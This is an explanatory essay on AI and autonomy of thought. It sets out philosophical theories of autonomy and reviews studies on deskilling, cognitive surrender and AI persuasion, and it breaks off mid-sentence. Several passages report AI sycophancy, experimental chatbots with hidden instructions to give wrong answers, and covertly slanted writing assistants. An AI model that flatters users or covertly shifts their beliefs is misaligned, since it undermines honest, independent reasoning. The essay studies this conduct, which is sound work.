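# Can human oversight and limits on AI use protect independent human thinking?

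## What is autonomy of thought, and when does influence take it away?

Autonomy of thought means being able to form and revise beliefs and values for reasons one can examine and endorse as one's own, and actually doing so. People now use AI systems, chiefly chatbots, to help them write, study, plan and decide. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), at least 700 million people use the leading systems each week. Critics of heavy AI use worry that people may lose some of this autonomy, perhaps without noticing, and perhaps while the AI does nothing that anybody would call dangerous. Others expect little loss, or even a gain, since a tool that explains a hard subject clearly gives people more to reason with.

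Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system, judge its outputs and can correct or stop it. A limit on action restricts what the system may do in the world, for example by allowing it only to answer questions. A limit on use restricts who may use AI, when, for how long and for which tasks. Whether any of these common safeguards keeps people thinking for themselves depends on what thinking for oneself means. Bengio and colleagues say that AI's effects on autonomy are hard to measure partly because researchers have no agreed definition of it.

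### What makes a thought one's own

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the conditions philosophers have proposed for autonomy into two families. Competency conditions include the capacity for rational thought, self-control, and freedom from problems such as systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions, which philosophers have debated most, concern whether the desires and values a person acts on are really their own.

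Harry Frankfurt's account of acting freely starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker wants a cigarette (a first-order desire) and may also want that craving to stop controlling what she does (a second-order desire). For Frankfurt, she acts freely when she wholeheartedly wants to act on the desire that moves her. If she smokes while wishing that a different desire moved her, she does not act freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that Frankfurt meant this as a theory of free will. Writers on autonomy later adopted it. It extends fairly easily to beliefs, since someone can examine why she holds an opinion and then either stand by it or feel a little embarrassed by it.

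The idea faces two objections. The first concerns what it means to "identify" with a desire. If it only means admitting that the desire is there, an addict can identify with her addiction. If it means approving of the desire, people lose their autonomy over every trait they dislike in themselves, which seems too harsh. The second objection is a regress. Suppose a woman who grew up hearing that wives should obey their husbands notices her wish to obey and approves of it. Her approval came from the same upbringing as the wish. To confirm that the approval is her own, she would need a third-order judgement, and then a fourth to confirm the third. Each new judgement raises the same problem, because being of a higher order doesn't make it more her own.

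John Christman tried to stop the regress by looking at how a person came to have the desire. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 1993) sets out Christman's test in full. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she paid attention to how it developed and did not resist, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. The obedient wife may now fail the test, if her upbringing taught her not to ask such questions.

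In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) conceded that his focus on desires had been too narrow and hoped that the test would also cover values, character traits and other states of mind. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, reads the historical condition as also applying to how a person acquired her beliefs. This extension makes the test directly relevant to AI. Suppose a man spends his evenings for a month complaining to a chatbot that agrees with every complaint, and comes to believe that a colleague is out to get him. To apply the test, we would ask whether he would have gone along with that process if he had seen it laid out from the start.

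Christman admitted that tests of this kind are hard to apply, because what someone would have done under other circumstances can depend on accidents that have nothing to do with autonomy. He also noticed that people judge a result and its history differently. He might, for example, love being able to play the piano but hate the methods of the crotchety teacher who taught him. According to Mele, Christman further adjusted his account in correspondence, saying that he wanted the rationality condition to apply to the person now, as well as to the past in which the desire developed. An acceptable history would therefore not be enough if the person could no longer think rationally.

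Defenders of relational accounts, many of them feminist philosophers, objected that older theories ignored how parents, friends and a native language shape a person. On their view, other people help to make autonomy possible. A child learns to give reasons because somebody asks for them, and an adult keeps enough confidence to hold an unpopular opinion partly because others treat her as someone worth hearing. The encyclopedia raises a fair doubt about whether such relationships are part of autonomy or only cause it. Runaway slaves sought freedom while those around them denied that they could decide anything for themselves, which suggests that recognition helps a great deal but isn't strictly necessary. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, adds that the philosopher Anderson extends this social "scaffolding" to buildings and technology. If that is right,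 a well-made AI tutor could be part of what makes a person autonomous, and a machine's influence on someone's thinking would not by itself show that the thinking wasn't autonomous.

These accounts differ on whether someone remains autonomous if she thinks it over calmly and then decides to let an AI settle everything from now on. For proceduralists, who care only about how she reached the decision, she may. Philosophers who also require substantive independence say she does not, because she now lives under another's direction, however freely she chose it. Under the definition at the head of this section, her decision to hand over was her own, but the beliefs she takes in afterwards are hers only to the extent that she still has reasons for trusting their source and could re-examine those reasons.

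### Freedom, free will and independence

Autonomy of thought differs from freedom of action. In the usage of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, freedom concerns whether people can do what they want, while autonomy concerns the wants themselves. A prisoner with a shelf of books may think for herself all day long. A shopper with money and a free afternoon may want nothing that an advertiser did not put in front of him. (The legal right to freedom of thought is a separate matter again.)

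Free will is also a different subject from autonomy, though the two get confused. Cavalli's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* treats free will as mainly a metaphysical question about causes and autonomy as mainly a normative one, about acting for reasons a person can call her own. He cites Benjamin Libet's experiments of the 1980s, in which electrodes on the scalp detected preparation for a finger movement hundreds of milliseconds before people reported intending to move. Daniel Dennett thought that such findings probably showed only a lag between the action and conscious awareness of deciding. Whether or not Dennett was right, we still need to distinguish a voter who weighed the arguments from one who was fooled by a forged video, and we can't do that from the physics of their brains.

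*AI and Epistemic Agency* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) makes a similar point with a borrowed example. Claire grew up among racists, believes that white people are superior, and later learns that science doesn't support this belief. In principle she can still drop it, and neither an AI nor a propagandist removes that freedom. But if her feeds and search results keep giving her reasons to believe it, dropping it becomes harder. Claire then has less of what Coeckelbergh calls "epistemic agency", meaning control over how one forms and revises one's beliefs. This makes the loss a matter of degree, which seems right.

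It is a mistake, though a tempting one, to equate autonomy of thought with independence. A man who rejects whatever his doctor tells him is independent of his doctor, but he may be reasoning very badly. The encyclopedia mentions the brash teenager who insists on going her own way out of unearned confidence. Independence matters when it frees a person from something that interferes with her reasoning, which a good teacher does not do.

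Basic autonomy is the status of an adult who can speak and answer for herself, and any sensible account must grant it to most adults. Ideal autonomy is full authenticity with no distorting influence, and perhaps nobody has ever reached it. A heavy chatbot user who falls a bit further short of the ideal still has basic autonomy. Respect for basic autonomy is the standard argument against paternalism, which means overriding people's wishes for their own good. A government that limits competent adults' use of AI to protect their thinking faces that argument directly.

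### Four things a person or a society can lose

"Losing the ability to think for oneself" covers several different losses, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

The ability to reason unaided is a competence that includes following an argument, spotting a bad inference and working out an answer without AI. Researchers can test it by taking the tool away.

A person can lose the habit of reasoning while keeping the ability. An accountant may be able to check a column of figures but, after a year of correct ones from the software, never do it. Her ability is intact, at least for now, but her reliance has grown, meaning that she follows the software's output instead of her own judgement more often. The habit is part of autonomy of thought because the definition includes exercising the capacity as well as having it, though nobody has to exercise it constantly. The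 philosopher Sarah Buss, whom the encyclopedia discusses, points out that acts done on a whim sometimes express a person's deepest commitments better than acts the person has critically reviewed.

Frankfurt and Christman were trying to define what makes a person's beliefs and values her own. Someone with modest skill at argument may have this ownership in full, while a brilliant debater may lack it if she uses her skill only to defend convictions that somebody led her to adopt without her noticing.

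Finally, a society can lose its supply of differing views. Its members draw on those views when they examine what they believe, though strictly the society itself has no mind whose autonomy it could lose. Coeckelbergh borrows the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's notion of an epistemic bubble, a social structure that leaves out relevant voices, perhaps by accident. A person inside one may reason carefully and reach her own conclusions, yet have few views to consider. The loss is hard to notice from the inside because people don't know which arguments they haven't heard. It also matters for politics, because in Jürgen Habermas's theory laws get their legitimacy from actual public discussion among the people who live under them, and that discussion is poor if everyone brings the same material to it.

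Bengio and colleagues describe autonomy in terms of competence, authenticity, and agency (the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices). This description covers personal losses of autonomy reasonably well, but they call the idea that such losses could add up to broad social effects "highly speculative" for now.

### Nobody thinks alone

If autonomy means freedom from outside influence, no one has ever had it. Cavalli quotes the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who told an interviewer in 1990 that the idea of a person "absolutely outside any external influence" was nonsense, a philosophical fantasy. Castoriadis saw autonomy as an ongoing process. Cavalli builds on this and suggests placing autonomy on a scale from complete determination to self-determination, where a person's position shifts with circumstances.

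People depend on others for much of what they know. Hardly anyone who believes that the Earth is billions of years old has dated a rock. People learn this from books and teachers, and they would be foolish to wait until they could check for themselves. Why should learning it from a chatbot be worse? Coeckelbergh reports a possible difference proposed by Ori Freiman. A belief that someone gets from a conversational AI is not quite testimony, because no human is its source, and not quite an instrument reading, because it arrives in ordinary language. That is a reason to look for other grounds for trust, such as a record of accuracy, but it does not show that the trust is misplaced, since a well-tested system may deserve more trust than a careless person.

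A more radical version of the objection comes from the extended-mind view, on which tools outside the skull can be part of a person's thinking. Someone who does long division on paper thinks as she writes, using the paper to hold and order some of the steps, and could not finish without it. Drawing on the biologist Francisco Varela, Cavalli similarly argues that human autonomy emerges from brain, body and environment together. If so, the phrase "reason unaided" oddly separates a person's reasoning from tools that are part of it. Cognitive offloading, or handing a mental task to an external aid, would change how a person thinks without any loss.

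One can accept most of this and still distinguish a chatbot from a sheet of paper. The paper holds what its owner wrote on it, but a company can change its chatbot overnight for commercial reasons, and the user may never learn that part of her extended mind now works differently. The more seriously we take the idea that tools are part of the mind, the more we should care who else can change them.

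The standard reply to the objection is that a person can be influenced and still be autonomous, as long as she can examine the influence, contest it and withdraw from it. Liberal philosophers argued this way long before chatbots. When critics said that people cannot step outside their culture, they replied that nobody has to step outside all of it at once, because it is enough to reflect on one practice or belief at a time. Gerald Dworkin likewise revised his theory of autonomy. He dropped the explicit requirement that a person identify with her desires and instead required, among other things, that she be able to ask whether she does.

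Autonomy cannot always require being able to withdraw from an influence, since nobody can withdraw from her native language and it would be odd to call everyone unfree for that reason. Christman answers that a person lacks autonomy with respect to a feature of herself she cannot change only if, on reflection, she feels alienated from it. This works for a native language but less well for an influence that is good at making people comfortable, because a flatterer's victim does not feel alienated.

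People are not very good at examining their own thinking. Cavalli describes experiments at Lund University in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and were then given the one they had rejected. Most didn't notice the switch and explained why they had chosen that face. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman discusses the broader worry that theories of autonomy seem to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. A chatbot user's sincere report that she thought something through herself is therefore weak evidence that she did, since people can sincerely defend choices they never made.

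It also matters what happens to a person who withdraws. A student who would only work slowly for an afternoon after giving up an AI is in a different position from one who would now fail the course without it, although both can stop using it in principle. Claire's case was similar in this respect.

The reply still holds, but as a claim about degrees and conditions. It is useful to ask whether people have other sources within reach, the skill and time to compare them, and a way to leave that does not ruin them. Outsiders can check most of these conditions without knowing what anyone is thinking. Asking people whether they feel in charge of their opinions is less useful and will not settle much.

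### Persuasion and manipulation

Some influences fail this standard by design. Persuasion gives a person reasons to weigh, while manipulation bypasses or exploits her reasoning. Christman's test suggests a rough way to tell them apart, by asking whether the influence would still work if she saw how it worked. A doctor who shows a patient the results of a drug trial can explain exactly what he is doing without becoming less persuasive. But a fake countdown clock on a shopping site works only if the customer doesn't know it is fake.

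Coeckelbergh ties manipulation to intention. His example is a political operator who uses AI to profile people like Claire and send them racist propaganda. He distinguishes this from epistemic bubbles and what he calls the defaulting of statistical information, which are usually unintended. If an AI tool keeps offering Claire a correlation between skin colour and success in her society, she may hold on to her old belief even though the correlation doesn't show what causes it. This can happen without anyone lying to her, and perhaps without anyone intending her to draw a conclusion.

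Intention seems the wrong test for manipulation by AI, though. Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, can arise because people rate agreeable answers highly and developers train on those ratings. This can happen even if no one at the company wants users to believe anything false. Sycophancy still exploits a weakness in the user's reasoning, so it counts as manipulation if we judge by how the influence works, though that doesn't settle who is to blame.

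Nudges fall between rational persuasion and manipulation. A supermarket that puts organic vegetables by the door gives no reasons and forbids nothing. The customer can walk past, and the arrangement might influence her even if a sign explained it. The distinction between persuasion and manipulation also doesn't capture effects on a society as a whole. If a single source gave everyone in a country excellent reasons, it would manipulate nobody, and each person might properly own the belief she ended up with, but the country could still be left with fewer differing views.

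### A navigator and a forest

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. To identify harm to a person's thinking from a transcript, they call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions are misaligned with those values. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed severe potential for such harm. Two of their examples show what the definition includes and what it leaves out.

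The first is about deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Someone who once navigated by the stars gets GPS and forgets how. Sharma and colleagues don't count this as disempowerment, because they think deskilling disempowers people only when the lost skill is essential for seeing the world accurately, judging by their own values or acting on those values. That is surely right as far as it goes. The navigator knows where she is more precisely than before and still chooses her own port. She has lost an ability and a habit, but her beliefs and values are as much her own as before.

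We can probably generalize from the harmlessness of GPS to spelling and mental arithmetic, but much less to judgement. Most navigators who have forgotten how to steer by the stars can still notice a faulty GPS in some other way, such as by seeing that the coastline does not match the chart. But people use the skill of weighing evidence to check every source, including whatever has replaced that skill. It is less clear how someone who can no longer judge an argument would discover that her adviser argues badly.

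In the other example, a citizen is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, and she talks it over with an AI assistant. She may come away believing that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there, or the reverse. Or she may have the facts right, but the conversation presses her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs should override environmental protection. Sharma and colleagues add "or vice versa" here as well, since they object to the pressure whichever view it favors. Or the conversation may distort neither her beliefs nor her values, but she is short of time, asks the assistant to write her comment to the authorities, and sends a text that does not express her position.

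The definition does not exactly match autonomy of thought, because Sharma and colleagues stress that they are judging outcomes, not capacities. A citizen who carefully reads an honest survey and happens to be misled by it counts as disempowered to that extent because her belief is false, even though she formed it for reasons she could examine. A neighbour who repeats whatever the assistant tells him about the forest does not count as disempowered if the assistant is correct, although he might have repeated an error just as readily. His belief would be his own if he had some reason to trust the assistant on this subject, such as having compared its answers with the survey once or twice. Deferring for such a reason is sensible, and Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as a harm in itself.

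Changing one's mind is no harm either. Suppose the assistant tells the citizen how many families in the town need work. She sleeps on it, talks to her sister, and decides that the houses matter more to her than the trees. Her view has changed as much as it did under pressure, but this time she could go back over each step and still stand by her decision.

The failures also differ in how easily she could correct them. She would discover the false belief if she checked a second source about the site, and she would notice a comment that misstates her position if she read the draft before sending it. But if the conversation has already shifted her values, reading the draft will not help, because she will compare it with her new values and find that it matches them.

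## Does relying on AI weaken people's ability to think for themselves?

Researchers take the AI away to test whether people have lost the ability to reason without it. They also make the AI give wrong answers and watch whether anyone notices, to test whether people have lost the habit. In the trials so far, people who let an AI answer for them tend to do somewhat worse once it is gone. People who use it for hints and explanations mostly do as well as those who had no AI, and sometimes better. Nobody has yet shown whether years of ordinary use make adults worse at reasoning.

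### How the loss would happen

Suppose a student gives an algebra problem to a chatbot. She misses practice in recalling a method, trying it, noticing that it has failed and finding the mistake, so she improves more slowly or gets rusty. The next problem then looks harder, so she relies on the chatbot more and practises even less. Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) call this a "cognitive debt cycle" in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*.

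Conditions that make practice feel harder often produce more lasting learning than conditions that make it go smoothly, a pattern psychologists call desirable difficulties. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) applies this to AI and argues that if struggle is part of how people learn, an assistant that removes it also takes away some of the learning.

The cycle may also make people less willing to try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) suggests two ways this could happen. Someone who has watched a chatbot solve problems in seconds may come to expect that speed, so that ten minutes of her own work seems unreasonably long. She also gets fewer chances to find out what she can do alone, and may give up on problems she could have solved.

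If all this is right, learners have more to lose than experts, at least at first. An expert who hands a familiar task to AI may get rusty, but a beginner may never learn the skill. Fan distinguishes people who use AI to apply a skill they already have from people who are still learning it. The same person can be in both groups, as when a senior programmer starts using an unfamiliar code library.

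### Taking the assistant away

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised trials with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited and paid through the research platform Prolific. In the first, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, which progressed from problems like 5/6 − 1/3 to three-step calculations. About half, chosen at random, had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given the model each problem with its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get a correct reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems without AI. People could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for skipping or answering incorrectly.

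On the last three problems, people who had earlier had access to the AI solved 57 percent and skipped 20 percent, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent. But the trial had a flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the AI could solve that many without knowing any arithmetic. After all exclusions, the AI group had lost 6 of its 191 members and the other group 43 of 163. The AI group therefore probably still included people as weak at arithmetic as those excluded from the other group.

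The second trial, with 667 people, fixed this. Everybody took a short pretest without help, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. People without AI also had a sidebar, which showed solutions they had already seen and disappeared when the AI did. The gap shrank to 71 percent against 77, or 0.20 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread), which psychologists usually call a small effect. The AI group skipped 10 percent of the problems and the other group skipped 7 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

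For the third trial, Liu and colleagues gave 201 people reading questions from practice material for the SAT, the American college entrance test. After five questions with the AI, people got 76 percent of the last three right, while people who had worked without it got 89 percent, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations. They also skipped 8 percent against 1. (An answer in under five seconds counted as a skip, because nobody could have read the passage in that time.)

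Each of these sessions lasted about 15 minutes or less, and a skill learned at school probably doesn't fade that fast. The people without AI had just practised on similar problems, which may explain part of the gap. Annoyance at losing a handy tool may explain some of it too, since people could give up without penalty. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately afterwards and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Still, unaided performance dropped in all three trials, and that deserves to be taken seriously. The evidence on giving up is weaker, because the best-controlled fraction trial did not clearly show that the AI group as a whole gave up more.

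How people used the AI seems to have mattered. After the second trial, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked it for answers, and 27 percent said they had asked for hints or clarifications. Those who asked for answers solved 65 percent of the test problems and skipped 13 percent. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent and skipped 5 percent, about the same as people who never had an AI.

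However, people chose for themselves how to use the AI, which may have skewed the comparison. The 37 people who said they had not used it at all solved 89 percent of the problems, well above the 77 percent of the group that never had it. Having an AI they didn't use can't have improved their fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, and the answer-seekers may have been less so. The groups did not differ significantly on the pretest, but it had only three easy problems and may have missed real differences.

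### Better work, less learning

People in these trials did better than others while they had the AI and worse once it was gone. These results are compatible because the two scores measure different things. Fan writes *Y* for what someone produces with help and *K* for what they can do without it, with *K*₀ before a period of AI use and *K*₁ after. Learning is the change, Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀, and a proper test of it includes what the person still knows after a delay and whether they can apply it to new problems. If an assistant supplies a correct answer whatever the student does, *Y* goes up while Δ*K* may be zero or negative, and a teacher cannot detect this by marking the homework.

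*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes the same divergence in an experiment with logic puzzles. The researchers randomly assigned people to cheap or expensive AI help. People asked for more help when it was cheap, and they scored higher with AI than they did later on their own.

The clearest case in Fan's review is a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Compared with students who never had a chatbot, those given an ordinary one built on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scored 48 percent higher on practice problems but 17 percent lower on a later exam without AI. Other students used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions. They scored 127 percent higher on practice problems, and the researchers detected no deficit on the exam. Fan reports no exam gain for them either, so they apparently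 learned no more than the students without a chatbot.

Professionals can show the same pattern when they learn something new. Fan describes a trial in which Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software engineers learn an unfamiliar code library. Those who had an AI didn't finish significantly faster, and they scored 17 percent lower on a quiz afterwards.

Fan also reviews trials in which AI helped people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave an AI assistant to some of 211 students and later tested everyone without it, under supervision. The students given the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher and kept most of that gain a week later. Those who asked it to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. In a trial of 968 adults by Kumar and colleagues (2026), people practised communicating with empathy while an AI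 judged and guided their attempts, rather than doing the task for them. They improved by nearly a full standard deviation on most measures, which is a very large effect.

These trials are as well designed as those that found negative effects, and they rule out the simple claim that using AI makes people worse at thinking. In Fan's reading, the effect seems to depend on whether the person or the AI does the mental work, though no trial has assigned that directly. Researchers can randomly assign a student a chatbot that gives hints, but they can't control whether she thinks about the hints.

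Reviews that pool many studies are even more favourable. Deng and colleagues (2025), whom Fan cites, found that using ChatGPT produced an average gain of 0.7 standard deviations. But that figure measures performance, and reviewers who separate performance from learning describe a short-term boost that may or may not carry over to work without the tool. For mathematics education, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) estimate a gain of 0.42 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.13 to 0.72. They also warn of substantial publication bias, meaning that successful experiments are more likely to be published than failed ones. Liang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 56 studies and found that people learned best when they kept a high degree of control, but only 21 percent of the studies met minimum standards for sample size. AI can help people learn, but the evidence is too weak to put much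 weight on the size of the average gain.

It is also unclear how often people use AI in the helpful way when no researcher is guiding them. Fan cites an analysis in which Anthropic classed nearly half of some 575,000 student conversations as direct requests with minimal engagement. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) studied 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problem a chatbot can solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised tests of what they had retained. Cheating and weaker learning together would explain these results rather well, though the study was not a randomised trial.

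*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more AI-reliant improved more slowly, except for those who had been on the rosters of two elite student competitions. The strongest programmers may use AI to help them practise, while many others have it do the work for them. Alternatively, talented people may improve however they practise. Practice records alone can't show which explanation is right.

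### When the AI is wrong

People who can still reason well may not bother to when a chatbot is available. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from ordinary cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while still thinking about the rest.

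Shaw and Nave tested for it with seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever they wanted. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

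People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 93 percent of the time if it was right and 80 percent of the time if it was wrong. People who worked alone solved 46 percent of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71 percent when it was right and 32 percent when it was wrong.

The 80 percent figure overstates how far people surrendered their judgment to the chatbot. Its wrong answer was always the tempting one, which many people would have given without help, and those who consulted it may have been the ones who were stuck. The fall from 46 to 32 percent is a fairer measure of the bad advice's effect. That is still a considerable drop for people who had time to think and were free to ignore the chatbot.

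In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate but hardly changed how often they followed wrong advice. In the third, Shaw and Nave tried to motivate some participants by paying them 20 cents for each correct answer, with an entry into a $20 lottery, and telling them after every puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42 percent of the time, about twice as often as those without pay or feedback. But they still followed it more than half the time, even though the feedback gave them many chances to notice that the chatbot was unreliable. They solved 46 percent of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64 percent when they had no chatbot.

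These results don't show that anyone became worse at puzzles, and Shaw and Nave also say that deferring to a better reasoner can be sensible. The assistant got about half of the puzzles wrong, which is far worse than people are used to, so some participants may have trusted it because of their experience with better systems. Still, it is worrying for independent thinking that people's reliance depended so weakly on whether the answers were right. People who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its mistakes.

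### Confidence and habits

If the cycle holds, people should also lose confidence, but the results seem to conflict with this. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot were more confident in their answers than people without it (77 versus 65 out of 100), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, reports on research in which AI users did better on logic tests but overestimated how well they had done. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people given AI advice are also less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and accuracy is rewarded.

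Sarah Baldeo of Middlesex University, by contrast, found lower confidence among people who relied on AI more. She recruited 1,923 working adults through professional networks, online forums and LinkedIn, according to AfroTech's *Study finds more reliance on GenAI is linked to lower confidence*. They used AI as they normally would on simulated work tasks, such as planning under uncertainty. People who challenged the AI's output were more confident in their own reasoning and felt more strongly that the work was theirs. Baldeo told reporters that the problem was passive acceptance, not AI use itself (Allwork.Space, *AI reliance undermines confidence at work, new study finds*, 2026). But she did not assign anyone to accept AI output passively, so low confidence may have caused the reliance instead of resulting from it.

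These findings can all be true because they concern different kinds of confidence. A consultant may be more confident that a plan she made with AI is right, but less confident that she could have written it herself. Both changes would reinforce the cycle, because she would have less reason to check the plan and trying without AI would seem pointless.

Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities about their habits of thought. Students who used AI more in their coursework reported less reflection, less critical thinking and a weaker need to understand things. In the statistical model, students whose AI use was one standard deviation higher reported reflection 0.66 standard deviations lower, critical thinking 0.41 lower and need to understand 0.21 lower. Students who enjoyed technology and were confident with computers were more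 prone to this pattern, and experience with AI did not protect against it.

The survey covers real coursework over a longer period than any 15-minute trial. But all the answers came from one questionnaire at one time, and Choudhuri and colleagues say they found associations, not causes. The results are consistent with AI use weakening the habit of reflection, but also with students who already disliked reflecting being more likely to use a chatbot. Students were also describing their own habits, which people don't always see accurately.

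### Doctors before and after AI

Doctors offer a better test of deskilling because hospitals often have records of how well doctors performed before they used AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling. The study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

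Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI, some in the three months before AI came into routine use and some in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. That is a large drop, and a missed adenoma can be fatal. But the study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients or the season may have contributed. The statistical uncertainty alone allows for a fall of anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

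A Norwegian trial found no such drop in doctors' ability to find polyps without AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The seven less experienced doctors did so in 31.9 percent of examinations before AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent after it was removed. Once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the rates before and after AI were practically the same. The six experienced doctors went from 28.3 to 26.7 and then 27.2 percent, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

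Pedersen and colleagues offer an explanation for the contrast. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when the researchers measured how they did without it in others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The loss may therefore disappear once people go back to working without AI. That would be good news, but few hospitals plan to remove newly installed software.

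The Norwegian result is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. AI did not help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and beginners normally improve with time, which could hide a loss. Neither study randomised the order of the phases, so other factors could explain both results.

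Other colonoscopy research is more reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced, and doctors who were already good at detection improved faster. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. Finding polyps is also a visual skill, and AI use may not affect the ability to weigh an argument in the same way.

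### How long the effects last

Among the randomised trials in Fan's review, Barcaui (2025) waited the longest before testing students without AI, giving 120 students a surprise test after 45 days. Students who had studied with unrestricted chatbot use scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. The loss had therefore lasted well beyond the study sessions, which the trials by Liu and colleagues could not show.

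The colonoscopy studies ran longer, but they lacked random assignment, and the doctors were gaining experience throughout. None of these researchers randomly assigned people to use AI every day for years, which is about how long it would take to see whether the cycle reinforces itself. The losses might build up, or they might level off as people learn which tasks they need to keep doing themselves.

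## Does AI change what people believe and value?

An AI can change what a person believes without weakening her skills. In experiments, chatbots that argue for a position change people's opinions more than expert human persuaders do, though most of the change fades within months. Writing assistants with a hidden slant also shift opinions, usually without the writer noticing. A chatbot that keeps agreeing with someone can make her surer of what she already thinks, and this seems to do harm in a small share of real conversations. A change of belief isn't by itself a loss of autonomy, so it also matters how each change happens.

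### Chatbots that argue

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, whose methods the researchers had registered in advance. Several of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The experiments included 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted, typically for about 14 minutes, with a persuader who argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. The software randomly matched them with a human or an AI, and nobody told them which. Others chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, so that the researchers could subtract any change unrelated to persuasion.

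The AI systems shifted people's opinions by about 13 points, more than any of the human groups did. Ordinary people recruited online shifted opinions by 4.7 points, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations, shifted them by 6.9. The researchers also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to humans.

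Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and used more facts, but did not become significantly more persuasive.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across all the persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims predicted very well how far opinions moved, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. People's sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to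 the share of the partner's claims that were false.

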